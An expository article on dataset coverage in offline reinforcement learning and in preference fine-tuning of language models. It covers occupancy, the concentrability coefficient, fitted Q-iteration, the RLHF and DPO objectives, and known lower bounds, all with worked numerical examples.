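# Dataset coverage in reinforcement learning and in fine-tuning language models from human preferences

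## Learning from fixed data and fine-tuning from preferences

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner uses rewards to learn how to make decisions. Coverage measures how well the learner's data represent the situations in which its behaviour will later matter. That behaviour is described by a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Every definition of coverage concerns when data gathered under one policy allow a sound judgement of another.

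Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same illness. Doctors gave 990 of them the standard drug, and 80% recovered. The other ten, chosen at random, received a new drug, and nine recovered. The new drug looks better, but the standard error of its recovery rate is about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the standard drug. With one fewer recovery, the two rates would have been equal. Only those ten records could be used to evaluate a policy of giving everyone the new drug. That policy would choose the new drug 100 times as often as the doctors did. This number is called the density ratio, and most definitions of coverage put a bound on it. If no patient had received the new drug, even a million more records of the standard drug would not help evaluate the policy.

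An algorithm that searches such records for the best treatment makes the problem worse, because it favours the treatment with the highest estimate, and estimates from few cases are the most likely to be far too high. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), a study of sepsis patients' records, recounts a criticism of earlier work of this kind. The criticism is that doctors' usual treatments for severely ill patients have consistently low rewards, while rarer treatments can have high but noisy estimated values, so an algorithm may learn to recommend dangerous treatments. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis.

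### States, actions and occupancy

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the decision-maker observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r = R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In the medical version that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sketch, the actions are tests and treatments, and the decision-maker observes symptoms and test results. A policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Its value is the total reward it collects on average,

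$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same average for a run that starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on.

Policies differ in the states they lead to as well as in the actions they take there. A different first treatment leaves the patient in a different condition on the second day, and so puts different decisions before the doctor. The occupancy of a policy captures both effects. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define it as

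$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi[s_t = s,\ a_t = a].$$

This is the discounted frequency with which $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$; the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to one. Each such visit pays $R(s,a)$, so the value of the policy is an average of rewards under its occupancy:

$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

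A dataset also has a distribution over states and actions, called the data distribution. Estimating $V(\pi)$ from the dataset means estimating an average under $d^\pi$ using samples from the data distribution.

### Offline and online learning

In online learning, the algorithm gathers its own data. It repeatedly tries a policy, observes the results and changes the policy, so it corrects a bad guess about a rare action once it takes that action. In offline learning, the algorithm receives a fixed dataset, collected under some other policy, and must produce its final policy without any trials. Jiang and Xie attribute the interest in offline learning to the lack of accurate simulators for some environments. Most online algorithms learn in simulators, where early mistakes do no harm. Nobody has an accurate simulator of patients or students, and an algorithm that experiments on real ones may harm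 them before it has learned much.

A learner that cannot run new trials can make many more mistakes, even in an easy version of the problem. Levine and colleagues consider a learner that imitates an expert and has the correct action for every state in its data. Suppose it errs with probability $\epsilon$ in states like those in the data, and each run lasts $H$ steps. One mistake can lead it to states missing from the data, where it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. The learner has $H$ chances to make such a mistake, and up to $H$ more can follow each one, so the expected number of mistakes can grow as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can instead visit states under its own policy and obtain the correct actions there, the number grows only as $H\epsilon$. For runs of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these expressions give 10 and 0.1 mistakes, respectively.

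Offline reinforcement learning is harder than imitation because the learner has no correct actions to copy and aims to do better than the policy that produced the data. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions about courses of action nobody took. They assume the data reach the high-reward parts of the problem, because no algorithm can make up for data that miss them. They call formalizing this assumption an open problem, and coverage conditions are attempts to do it.

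The simplest setting where the issue arises is the contextual bandit, a decision process that ends after one step. A context $x$ is drawn from a distribution $\rho$, the policy chooses an action $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and a reward follows. Because there are no later states for the action to affect, the occupancy reduces to $\rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, and two policies differ only in the probabilities they assign to actions in each context.

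### Preference data and the objective

Theorists commonly treat fine-tuning a language model as a contextual bandit problem, in which the context is a prompt and the action is a whole response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, justify this simplification on the grounds that the transitions are deterministic, since the state after each word is just the text so far. The set of possible responses is finite but combinatorially large, so any dataset contains only a minute fraction of them.

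Fine-tuning starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model already trained on good example responses. For each prompt $x$, a person compares two responses drawn from a data distribution $\mu(\cdot \mid x)$ and picks the better one. This gives a dataset of triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The data distribution can be the reference policy or a different distribution.

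Preferences have to become rewards somehow, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A reward difference of 1 means that 73% of judgements favour the better response; a difference of 3 means 95%. The model excludes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also makes only differences visible: adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can never reveal that constant.

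The aim of tuning is a policy with high reward that stays near the reference policy. Formally it maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r^*(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the price of straying. The KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it depends on the order of the two. The objective uses the reverse KL,

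$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, instead averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over responses from the reference policy. Suppose a tuned model always gives one response, which the reference policy gives 1% of the time. The reverse KL is $\log 100$, about 4.6. The forward KL is infinite, because the tuned model never produces the other 99% of what the reference policy produces. The reverse KL is infinite when the tuned model gives positive probability to a response that the reference policy never gives.

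Song and colleagues stress that estimating the reverse KL requires new samples from the tuned model each time the model changes, whereas one fixed batch of responses from the reference policy is enough to estimate the forward KL throughout training.

### The optimal policy

The objective $J$ has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive for any reward function $r$. Fix a prompt and divide the bracket in $J$ by $\beta$. Both terms are averages over $y \sim \pi$, so they combine into

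$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper one:

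$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The expression can be written as $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \log Z(x)$, where $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the expression is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, provided the model can represent $\pi^*$.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is therefore the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by $\beta$. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the better one has probability 73% under $\pi^*$ at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1. A response that the reference policy never produces has probability zero under $\pi^*$, however high its reward.

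### RLHF with a reward model

The formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use, because $r^*$ is unknown and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model, approaches the optimum in two stages. It first fits a reward model $\hat r$, typically a copy of the language model with an output layer that produces a single number, by minimising

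$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

over the preference data. This is maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. The second stage is a loop. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, each response earns the score $\hat r(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. The average score over the policy's own samples is an estimate of $J$ with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$, so the loop measures the reverse KL directly as it goes.

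This procedure is partly online and partly offline. The responses in the second stage are on-policy data, sampled from the model in training. But all the human judgements are in the fixed dataset, so the reward model has to extrapolate from them to the policy's new responses. Rafailov and colleagues make an argument about coverage, without using the word, when they say that one reason for the KL penalty is to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate.

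### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a simpler alternative, dispenses with both the reward model and the loop. Its derivation reads the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences. Substituting the expression for both responses makes the term cancel:

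$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big).$$

The human preference probabilities now depend on the optimal policy and the reference policy alone. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences yields the DPO loss,

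$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

This loss is the reward-model loss with $\hat r$ replaced by $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the implicit reward of the policy. Training computes the probabilities of the two recorded responses under both models and adjusts $\pi_\theta$ to raise the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to the other. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get the most weight, and pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin get almost none. Training never samples responses from the policy, and although the loss contains $\beta$ and the reference policy, it has no term that averages over the tuned model's own samples.

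In the standard recipe, the pairs of responses come from the reference policy. Developers often prefer to reuse public datasets, whose responses may be distributed differently from the reference policy's. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a set of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown language model. They trained a stand-in reference policy on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch.

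### The claim of equivalence

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO in 2023 as a method that implicitly optimises the same objective as RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) generalised the argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Each reward function has an optimal policy, and the function's reward-model loss equals that policy's DPO loss. Every policy with the same possible responses as the reference policy is optimal for some reward function. Minimising one loss therefore also minimises the other, even if human preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as a minimiser with finite rewards exists. The first experiments did not contradict this. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's summaries did so 57% of the time.

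Others have since disputed the equivalence. Song and colleagues point to experiments from 2024 in which methods that sample from the model during training did better than offline ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence fails when the reference policy favours a rejected response so strongly that $\pi^*$ favours it too. The algebra above never requires $\pi^*$ to favour the preferred response, so their objection seems to concern whether the shared optimum is the right target and whether training reaches it, more than whether the two methods share an optimum.

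The equivalence argument matches the best solutions of the two losses, but it also leaves open which solution each procedure will find if there are several. A fixed set of pairs contains few of the possible responses, and many reward functions can fit those pairs equally well while differing on responses that nobody compared. During training, RLHF scores such responses with its reward model and penalises the policy for moving towards them, whereas DPO does neither. Whether that difference matters depends on what the data cover.

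## Global coverage: data that cover every policy

A learner can measure its errors only on its data, but the policy it chooses may lead to the situations where it errs far more often than they appear in the data. In the hospital example, the density ratio of 100 limits how much larger an estimate's average error can be under the policy of giving everyone the new drug than in the records. Global coverage sets such a limit for every policy at once.

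### From error on the data to error under a policy

Let $g(s,a)$ be the error of some estimate for action $a$ in state $s$, such as the estimated reward minus the true one. Training makes the average of $g^2$ small under the data distribution $\mu$. Judging a policy requires the average under a different distribution $\nu$, such as the policy's occupancy. Let $C$ be the largest value of the density ratio $\nu(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$. The error-translation lemma, which Jiang and Xie state for any power of the error, reads for squares

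$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[g^2] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g^2].$$

The proof rewrites the average under $\nu$ as a weighted average under $\mu$ and then replaces every weight with the largest one:

$$\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,g(s,a)^2 = \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,g(s,a)^2 \le C\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,g(s,a)^2.$$

A ratio of zero to zero counts as zero, and a positive number over zero counts as infinite. If the policy does anything that never occurs in the data, $C$ is infinite and the lemma gives no bound.

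Suppose 99% of the data concern a common action and 1% a rare one, and the estimate is exact for the common action but wrong by 1 for the rare one. The mean squared error on the data is only 0.01. A policy that always takes the rare action has a density ratio of 1/0.01 = 100, so the lemma bounds its mean squared error by 100 × 0.01 = 1. Its actual error is 1, so the bound would fail with any constant smaller than 100. If the errors are swapped, the mean squared error on the data is 0.99 and the bound is 99, but the policy's actual error is zero. The bound is tight only when all the error is where the ratio is largest. A guarantee has to cover that case because the location of the errors is unknown.

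The argument needs $g^2$ because a square is never negative, whereas plain errors can cancel. If an estimate is too high by 1 for one action and too low by 1 for another, its average error is zero on data split evenly between the two actions, but 1 or −1 under a policy that always takes one of them.

The lemma also shows how coverage affects the amount of data a learner needs. In many estimation problems, the mean squared error on the data falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. The error under the target distribution is then at most proportional to $C/n$, so $n$ records are at least as useful as $n/C$ records collected under the policy itself. In the hospital example, $n$ is 1,000 and $C$ is 100, so $n/C$ is ten, the number of patients who received the new drug.

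### Covering trajectories and covering state-action pairs

When a run has many steps, the density ratio depends on whether one counts a whole trajectory (the complete record of a run) or a single state-action pair as an outcome. In the same problem, the ratio can be a million for trajectories and 2 for state-action pairs.

Importance sampling, a standard way to evaluate one policy with another policy's data, works with whole trajectories. Let $\pi_D$ be the policy that collected the data and $\pi$ the one to evaluate. The method multiplies the total reward of each recorded trajectory by the weight

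$$\frac{\pi(a_0\mid s_0)}{\pi_D(a_0\mid s_0)}\times\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s_1)}{\pi_D(a_1\mid s_1)}\times\cdots\times\frac{\pi(a_{H-1}\mid s_{H-1})}{\pi_D(a_{H-1}\mid s_{H-1})}$$

and averages the results. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so this weight is the density ratio of the whole trajectory. The estimate is right on average, and it needs no model of the environment. But if the ratio at a single step can reach $C_A$, the weight can reach $C_A^H$, and the number of trajectories in Jiang and Xie's guarantee grows in proportion to that power. They call this the curse of horizon.

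Their example has one state and two actions, left and right. The data policy chooses at random, and the policy to evaluate always goes left. With 20 steps, a recorded trajectory consists entirely of left moves with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Importance sampling gives such a trajectory a weight of 1,048,576 and every other trajectory a weight of zero. With 1,000 trajectories, its estimate will almost always be zero, and about once in a thousand datasets it will be roughly a thousand times too large. Yet the same 1,000 trajectories contain about 10,000 left moves, which is plenty for learning the reward for going left. Going left has an occupancy of 1 under the policy and 1/2 in the data, so the ratio of occupancies is 2.

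Occupancy is enough here because what follows an action depends only on the current state, not on how the run got there (the Markov property). All the million or so action sequences pass through the same state, so data from one sequence inform the estimate for another. This advantage disappears when each history leads to a different state. Jiang and Xie make this point about problems where the true state is hidden and the learner uses the whole history instead. It applies equally to text, where the state is everything written so far. Importance sampling still works well for contextual bandits, which have only one step, and for policies very close to the data policy, since a ratio of 1.05 at each of 20 steps multiplies to only about 2.7.

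To benefit from occupancy coverage, an algorithm has to estimate Q-values. Let $f$ be an estimate of $Q^\pi$, and define

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ chooses $a'$. The difference $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$, the Bellman error, measures how far $f$ is from agreeing with itself one step later, and it is zero everywhere when $f = Q^\pi$. Along a run of $\pi$, add up the terms $f(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, discounting each by $\gamma^t$. Neighbouring values of $f$ cancel, leaving $f(s_0,a_0)$ minus the total reward. Averaging over runs gives

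$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_0,a_0)] - V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\big].$$

The left side is the mistake in the estimated value, and the right side is an average under the policy's occupancy, so the lemma can relate it to the squared Bellman error on the data. Jiang and Xie obtain, up to a constant factor,

$$\big|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)\big| \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

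Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of candidate functions, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, and $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio of $d^\pi$ to $\mu$. The ratio is no longer raised to the power $H$, but the guarantee requires a strong condition on $\mathcal{F}$ called completeness, which is important later in this section.

### The concentrability coefficient

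That bound applies to a policy fixed before anyone looks at the data. An optimising algorithm uses the data to choose its policy, so nobody knows beforehand which policy the data must cover. The classical solution is to require that the data cover every policy.

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, define the requirement in two steps. They call a distribution $\nu$ over state-action pairs admissible if some policy produces it at some time step $h$, so that $\nu(s,a) = \Pr[s_h = s, a_h = a]$. The policy may act at random and may change from step to step. The concentrability coefficient is the largest density ratio over all such distributions:

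$$C = \max_{\nu\ \text{admissible}}\ \max_{s,a}\ \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Global coverage, or all-policy concentrability, means that $C$ is finite, though guarantees are useful only when it is reasonably small. An occupancy is a weighted average of admissible distributions, so $C$ also bounds the occupancy ratio of every policy.

The coefficient came out of a mismatch between theory and practice. Early guarantees for approximate methods depended on the maximum error over all states. Munos (2003) pointed out in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* that most function approximators, including linear regression, instead minimise a weighted average of squared errors, which can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. Munos proved bounds in terms of such averages, and Chen and Jiang credit that work with the original definition of the coefficient. Szepesvári and Munos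 (2005) argued in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration* that requiring good approximation over the whole state space is both unrealistic and unnecessary.

*Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) then bounded the loss after a finite amount of sampling and computation. Its coefficient averages the concentration of future states over time steps, giving later steps less weight. The bound assumes a simulator that can supply sample transitions. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2008) proved a bound of this type for data from a single recorded trajectory, which is closer to the offline problem.

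Later definitions are less sensitive to a single extreme ratio. In *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010) replaced the largest ratio with the average squared ratio under the data. In the 99-to-1 example, a policy that takes the rare action 10% of the time has a largest ratio of 10 but an average squared ratio of only about 1.8. The policy's mean absolute error is 0.1, and the bound on it is 0.32 using the largest ratio and 0.13 using the average squared ratio. Chen and Jiang went back to the largest ratio for simplicity, since the refinements hardly affect the questions they wanted to answer.

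### Fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration is the standard algorithm for showing what global coverage achieves. It is also the theoretical prototype of deep Q-networks, a well-known family of algorithms that estimate Q-values with neural networks. The algorithm tries to find $Q^*$, the Q-values of the best policy, which satisfy $Q^* = \mathcal{T}Q^*$ for the operator

$$(\mathcal{T}f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\Big].$$

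The data are records of the form $(s,a,r,s')$. The algorithm starts from any function $f_0$ in $\mathcal{F}$. Round $k$ computes a target $r + \gamma\max_{a'} f_{k-1}(s',a')$ for each record, then sets $f_k$ to the function in $\mathcal{F}$ that predicts these targets from $(s,a)$ with the smallest squared error. In each state, the learned policy takes the action with the highest value under the final $f_k$.

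Chen and Jiang's proof follows an error from the regression to the final policy. Write $\|g\|_\nu$ for the square root of $\mathbb{E}_\nu[g^2]$. Each round is an ordinary regression whose correct answer is $\mathcal{T}f_{k-1}$, so if $\mathcal{F}$ contains that function, $\|f_k - \mathcal{T}f_{k-1}\|_\mu$ is at most some small $\eta$, with $\eta^2$ proportional to $V_{\max}^2\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n$. The lemma turns this into an error of at most $\sqrt{C}\,\eta$ under any admissible $\nu$. The errors of earlier rounds also carry over, because they affected the targets:

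$$\|f_k - Q^*\|_\nu \le \sqrt{C}\,\eta + \gamma\,\|f_{k-1} - Q^*\|_{\nu'}.$$

The distribution $\nu'$ lies one step further along. To sample from it, draw a pair from $\nu$, move to the next state, and take the action for which the larger of $f_{k-1}$ and $Q^*$ is highest. Some policy produces $\nu'$, so it is admissible too, and the same inequality applies to it. The proof needs the wide definition of admissibility at exactly this point, since the action in $\nu'$ depends on a function the algorithm has learned and can follow a different rule in each round. Applying the inequality $k$ times gives

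$$\|f_k - Q^*\|_\nu \le \frac{\sqrt{C}\,\eta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k V_{\max}.$$

The last step turns errors in Q-values into lost reward. The learned policy prefers its action to the optimal one only because $f_k$ is at least as high for it. The loss in any state is therefore at most the error on the optimal action plus the error on the chosen action. Summing over the steps of a run multiplies the bound by $2/(1-\gamma)$. After enough rounds the term in $\gamma^k$ vanishes, and the algorithm comes within $\epsilon V_{\max}$ of the best policy's value with probability at least $1-\delta$, given

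$$n = O\!\left(\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}\right)$$

records. The requirement is linear in $C$, so data that cover half as well must be twice as plentiful. The number of states does not appear, and squaring the number of candidate functions at most doubles the requirement.

The formula is more useful for such comparisons than for planning a study. Even with $C = 2$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it gives a sample size of two million times the logarithm, leaving out the constant factor. It also assumes that $\mathcal{F}$ contains every regression answer. If $\mathcal{F}$ misses them by a root mean squared error of up to $\kappa$, the bound on lost reward gains a term $2\sqrt{C}\,\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$, which more data cannot reduce. With $C = 100$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, that term is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more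 than 10, so the bound is uninformative.

### Environments that no dataset can cover

Leaving out important data can easily make offline learning fail. Chen and Jiang asked whether offline learning can also fail when someone who knows the environment's layout picks the best possible data distribution.

The smallest possible $C$ in that case follows from its definition. The data must give each state-action pair a probability of at least $1/C$ times the highest probability with which any policy reaches it at any step. The data probabilities add up to one, so $C$ is at least the sum of those highest probabilities. In the example with one state and two actions, the sum is 2, and data divided evenly between the actions give $C = 2$. In an environment where different policies can each reach a different place with certainty, the sum is at least the number of those places.

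Chen and Jiang's environment is a tree. Every action leads to a new state, and after $H$ steps the run reaches one of $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ leaves, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. One leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2 + \epsilon$, and every other leaf gives it with probability 1/2. The learner does not know which leaf is the better one. For every leaf there is a policy that always reaches it, so $C$ is at least $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ whatever the data. With two actions and 20 steps, there are over a million action sequences, as in the one-state example, but each now leads to a different leaf.

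Finding the better leaf takes on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^H\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ samples, even for an algorithm that chooses each sample after seeing the earlier results. An offline learner can do no better, because the tree's layout is known and its transitions are deterministic, so an exploring algorithm could collect any dataset and run any offline method on it. Chen and Jiang supply candidate functions that meet every representation condition in the upper bound, and the logarithm of their number is only $H\ln|\mathcal{A}|$, about 14 in the binary tree with 20 steps. The difficulty therefore comes from the coefficient, not the choice of functions. The theorem does not imply that every problem with a large $C$ is hard, but it rules out a general guarantee that does not depend on how widely policies can spread.

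Many environments with enormous numbers of states are much easier to cover. Chen and Jiang consider a robot that moves around a small grid and sees only camera images. There are a huge number of possible images, but a policy can change how often an image appears only by changing how often the robot visits each cell. They prove that some mixture of policies, with the actions chosen uniformly, gives a coefficient no larger than the number of hidden cells times the number of actions. For 100 cells and four actions, this is 400, however many images there are. They prove this by selecting at most 100 reachable distributions such that every other reachable distribution is a weighted sum of them, with weights between −1 and 1. The average of the selected distributions then covers all the others.

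The smallest coefficient that any data distribution can achieve therefore depends only on the environment and the set of policies. Jiang and Xie call this number coverability. They report a 2023 result that if coverability is low and the function class is complete, an online algorithm, which gathers its own data, can also learn efficiently without being given a well-spread dataset.

### Why coverage alone is not enough

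In ordinary supervised learning, it is usually enough for the set of candidate functions to contain the correct function. For Q-values, this condition is $Q^* \in \mathcal{F}$ and is called realizability. The bound for fitted Q-iteration requires a stronger condition called Bellman completeness, which means that $\mathcal{F}$ contains $\mathcal{T}f$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. It is needed because the correct function in round $k$ is $\mathcal{T}f_{k-1}$, which depends on the previous round's estimate.

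Without it, fitted Q-iteration can fail on data that cover everything. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this kind of algorithm can diverge even with infinite data and a one-parameter class that contains the right answer. An example needs only two states and one action. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero, so the true value is zero everywhere. The candidate functions assign $\theta$ to state 1 and $2\theta$ to state 2, and $\theta = 0$ is exactly right. Half the data come from each state, which makes the concentrability coefficient 2. The regression target in both states is $2\gamma\theta$, so the next parameter $\theta'$ minimises

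$$(\theta' - 2\gamma\theta)^2 + (2\theta' - 2\gamma\theta)^2,$$

which gives $\theta' = 1.2\,\gamma\theta$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the parameter grows by 14% each round. Starting from 1, it reaches about 700 after 50 rounds.

The same example shows that adding functions to a class can destroy completeness. A class that contains only the zero function is complete, because $\mathcal{T}$ maps zero to zero. Adding the functions $(\theta, 2\theta)$ destroys completeness, and adding all remaining functions of the two states restores it. A larger model may therefore do worse here, whereas in supervised learning it can only fit the truth better, given enough data. Jiang and Xie list this among the reasons why choosing a model is so hard in offline reinforcement learning. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, says that completeness can rarely be checked in practice.

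It is also hard to tell from a failed training run which condition was missing. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* that such algorithms often diverge in practice probably because of poor concentrability. In the two-state example, however, coverage is as good as it can be, so the function class alone can also cause divergence.

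Even if one algorithm fails, a better one might succeed with realizability and a small $C$. Chen and Jiang conjectured that none could, but they could not prove it, and they showed why the usual kind of proof would not work. Such a proof constructs a large family of environments that the learner cannot tell apart. But a learner that knows the family can build the extra functions it needs, and the amount of data it requires then grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, so even an exponentially large family is too small for the proof to work. Other researchers later proved impossibility results under weaker coverage conditions, or in environments that no data could cover, so poor coverage could still explain those failures.

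Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). For any number of states $S \ge 9$ and any discount factor between 1/2 and 1, they construct a family of environments with at most $S$ states and two actions. The concentrability coefficient is at most 16. The class $\mathcal{F}$ has only two functions but contains the Q-values of every policy, which is much more than realizability requires. Even so, any algorithm with fewer than a constant times $S^{1/3}$ samples loses a constant fraction of the largest possible total reward in at least one of the environments. The number of samples needed therefore grows without limit as states are added, even though the bound on the concentrability coefficient and the size of the function class stay the same.

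The construction relies on what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, in which the data include states that no policy can reach. An online learner would never encounter these states. An offline learner receives separate transitions and cannot tell which of them start from reachable states, because each state is reachable in some members of the family and unreachable in others. When states far outnumber samples, hardly any state appears twice, so the learner also cannot link the transitions together. The unreachable states create misleading correlations in the data. Concentrability allows this because it only limits how rare the reachable states may be.

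One might object that real data come from somebody's actual behaviour and so contain no unreachable states. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for data from a mixture of policies. The required number of samples is then at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}.$$

The data in this construction overrepresent states that are reachable but improbable. The result is also weaker for small coefficients. The middle term is only 4 at $C = 64$, the smallest value the theorem allows, and does not reach a million until $C$ is about 640. The theorem therefore rules out little when the data are realistic and coverage is very good, but it does exclude any guarantee that relies on realizability alone and grows only polynomially with both the coefficient and the horizon.

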